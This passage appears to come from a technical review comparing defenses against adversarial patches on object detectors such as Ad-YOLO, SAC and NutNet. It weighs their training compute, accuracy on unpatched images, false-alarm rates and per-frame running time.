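Ad-YOLO therefore takes more computing than the adversarial training it is compared with, because it includes that training. By the same arithmetic, $M_3$ takes between 67 and 79 GPU-days, depending on whether each round used one attack run or five.

The claim that a patch class takes few resources is fair for a developer who gets the patches ready-made. Zheng and colleagues have released APDE, so a developer can now start from its 94 patches and run only the final training. Computing that many patches at Ad-YOLO's rate of one per GPU-day would add 94 GPU-days.

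Computing the patches in Inria-Patch took only 20 of the total 100 GPU-days, so faster patch generation alone wouldn't save much. Avoiding the three intermediate models would save 48. Ji and colleagues needed those models to get varied patches, but IPG, the method of Lee and colleagues, produces varied patches directly and might make the intermediate models unnecessary. The total would then be 52 GPU-days even without faster patch generation, but the defense might be weaker, since training on IPG's patches did little to protect YOLOv5 from new attacks.

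### Other defenses' training costs

Training a separate patch finder can take much less computing. Liu and colleagues trained SAC's U-Net for about three hours on one GPU, then ran self-adversarial training on COCO for about eight hours on ten GPUs. The total was about 83 GPU-hours, or 3.5 GPU-days, not counting the time to generate 55,000 patched images for the first stage. The U-Net needs less computing partly because it is much smaller than an object detector.

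Liu and colleagues also adversarially trained Faster R-CNN for comparison. Each pass through COCO took about 32 hours on ten GPUs, so ten passes took 3,200 GPU-hours, or 133 GPU-days, which is 38 times as much as SAC's training. They acknowledge that longer training might have improved the result, but they didn't have the computing resources for it. These figures are only roughly comparable with Ad-YOLO's because they used a different type of GPU.

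Adversarial training has come to need less computing since then. *PBCAT* reports using about as much as standard training, although the method has to start from a network that someone else has already adversarially trained. Ad-YOLO's supposed computing advantage over adversarial training is therefore weak today, even for developers with ready-made patches.

### Accuracy on ordinary images

On the VOC 2007 test set, Ji and colleagues measured an mAP of 73.05% for YOLOv2 and 72.35% for Ad-YOLO. The average hides larger changes in both directions:

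| Class | YOLOv2 AP (%) | Ad-YOLO AP (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 56.64 | 53.42 | −3.22 |
| Bird | 73.61 | 71.05 | −2.56 |
| Potted plant | 51.20 | 48.90 | −2.30 |
| Person | 78.70 | 77.67 | −1.03 |
| Boat | 66.86 | 68.82 | +1.96 |
| Train | 82.31 | 85.98 | +3.67 |
| Mean of all 20 classes | 73.05 | 72.35 | −0.70 |

AP fell for 16 classes and rose for four. The median change was a loss of about one point, and the mean loss was smaller mainly because AP for trains rose so much. There is no obvious reason why adding a patch class would make trains easier to detect, so some of these changes are probably noise.

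Ji and colleagues report no repeated runs, which would show how much noise to expect. The classes all share one network, so a slightly unlucky training run could lower accuracy on most of them together. If the classes instead varied independently, and each were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 16 of the 20 would fall only about 0.6% of the time. Two more runs of each detector would give a better estimate of the noise and would take 64 GPU-days.

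On Inria's test photographs, person AP fell 1.2 points, from 88.13% to 86.91%. In the separate comparison with $M_1$, $M_2$ and $M_3$, Ad-YOLO lost about 1.5 points, while those three models lost between 0.6 and 1.6 without a patch label. Training on patched photographs may therefore account for the whole loss.

The comparison may also understate the loss of accuracy. The baseline YOLOv2 trained only on VOC, whereas Ad-YOLO also trained on Inria's photographs of pedestrians, which should have helped it on the Inria test. A YOLOv2 trained on VOC and unpatched Inria photographs would be a fairer baseline, and it might score above 88.13%.

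Other detectors may lose more, as the rebuilt Faster R-CNN version of Ad-YOLO in *PBCAT* did.

### Why the benchmark shows almost no loss

In APDE, Ad-YOLO seems to cost nothing. Zheng and colleagues ran each defense on unpatched images and measured mean person AP over their 11 detectors:

| Defense | Person AP on unpatched images (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 92.70 |
| SAC | 92.70 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 |
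| NAPGuard | 92.68 |
| *PAD* | 91.41 |
| Zmask | 90.99 |
| NutNet | 89.41 |
| Jedi | 87.86 |
| LGS | 86.64 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 |

The loss of 0.01 points doesn't contradict the loss of more than one point on Inria, because in the benchmark Ad-YOLO only supplies masks and an unchanged detector finds the people. The benchmark loss therefore depends only on whether false "patch" boxes cover real people, not on how retraining changed Ad-YOLO's own ability to find them. False boxes rarely covered people. YOLOv2, for example, scores 82.19% both with and without Ad-YOLO's masks.

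The result is still useful to anyone who wants to add a separate patch finder. The three defenses trained on examples of patches lose at most 0.02 points, while the six that look for other signs of a patch lose between 1.3 and 6.2. Liu and colleagues found much the same in their own tests, where SAC left Faster R-CNN's clean mAP on COCO at 49.0%, while adversarial training reduced it to 40.2%.

For a camera that rarely sees a patch, this small loss of accuracy on unpatched images can matter more than a better result under attack. NutNet averaged 0.6 points higher than NAPGuard under attack but lost 3.3 points more on unpatched images. If we weight the two figures by how often patches appear, NutNet scores higher than NAPGuard only when more than about 85% of images contain a patch. It scores higher than Ad-YOLO's masks, which recover fewer hidden people, when more than about 20% do. These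 shares are only a rough guide, because AP scores can't be combined this simply and a missed intruder may matter more than a missed passer-by.

### What gets mistaken for a patch

If Ad-YOLO labels a mural as a patch, it raises a false alarm without lowering person AP. The APDE test wouldn't detect this error, and neither would the VOC test, whose mAP covers only the 20 ordinary classes. Ji and colleagues don't report how often Ad-YOLO finds patches in unpatched photographs.

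A defense's false alarms depend on what it looks for. In the APRICOT study, colorful, highly textured objects triggered most of the patch detectors' false alarms. Braunegg and colleagues also tried an autoencoder that, like NutNet's, flags the parts of an image that it redraws badly, and it raised false alarms on foliage. Zheng and colleagues observed that NutNet and LGS tend to flag the background as a patch.

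Training on more photographs of murals, posters and printed shirts might make the detector less likely to mistake them for patches. These photographs need no patch boxes because they contain no patches. But someone has to collect them, whereas a program can make patched training images by pasting patches into existing photographs. A network that learns to ignore every bold print may also start to ignore patches.

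The version of SAC that Feng and colleagues retrained raised a false alarm on 0.4% of unpatched images. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 1,800 frames per minute. If frames were independent, a guard would get about seven false alarms per minute at that rate.

Consecutive video frames aren't independent, because each looks almost the same as the last. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% measured on separate photographs could therefore mean that about one camera in 250 raises a false alarm in every frame, perhaps because it faces a colorful mural, while the others raise none. In practice, people, vehicles and light also change the scene. Somebody in a bright shirt who takes ten seconds to cross the view could cause up to 300 false reports at 30 frames per second, though a well-designed system would group them into one event.

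This also limits what an operator gains by waiting for several detections in a row. If frames were independent, a false alarm rate of 0.4% would almost never produce five false alarms in a row, but a mural that the detector mistakes for a patch could cause all five. The operator could tell the system to ignore that part of the image, but an intruder with a patch could then stand in front of the mural.

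It makes more sense to count false alarms per visitor. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera, ten of them carry patches, and the system catches all ten. If it also raises a false alarm for 0.4% of the others, the guards get 400 false alarms, and one alarm in 41 is real. At the 5.5% rate of the canary and woodpecker method, about one alarm in 550 would be real. A guard who can dismiss an alarm by glancing at a screen might accept a 0.4% rate, but that rate would be too high for a system that automatically locks a door or stops a vehicle.

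Developers could measure the rate more realistically by testing on mostly unpatched images. Braunegg and colleagues suggest combining APRICOT with COCO's validation and test photographs, so that about 2.5% of the images contain a patch. That is still a far higher share than most cameras would record. Video from the site itself would be better because it would include the posters, plants and uniforms that the camera records every day.

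### Running time

An extra class adds almost no computation per image. In YOLOv2, applying the new filters to all 169 grid cells requires about 865,000 multiplications, while the rest of the network requires billions.

A separate network has to process the whole image again. A car traveling at 50 kilometers per hour covers 0.6 meters in the 44 milliseconds that Zheng and colleagues measured for SAC, 0.9 meters in the 62 milliseconds that Ad-YOLO takes to supply masks, and more than 400 meters in the half minute that *PAD* takes.

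SAC also has to run on every frame, so at 30 frames per second it needs 1.3 seconds of GPU time for each second of video, more than one GPU can supply. Ad-YOLO takes about 80 more GPU-days to train than SAC, but it adds almost no computing afterwards because it is itself the object detector. If all the GPUs were equally fast, SAC's extra computing would cancel out its shorter training after about two months with one camera, or about 15 hours with 100 cameras.

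Checking only one frame in ten would extend those periods to about 20 months and six days, respectively. For a large network of cameras, training an extra class therefore takes less computing than running a separate network, even if the training needs the full 100 GPU-days that Ad-YOLO used. A separate network takes less computing for a few cameras or for occasional checks.
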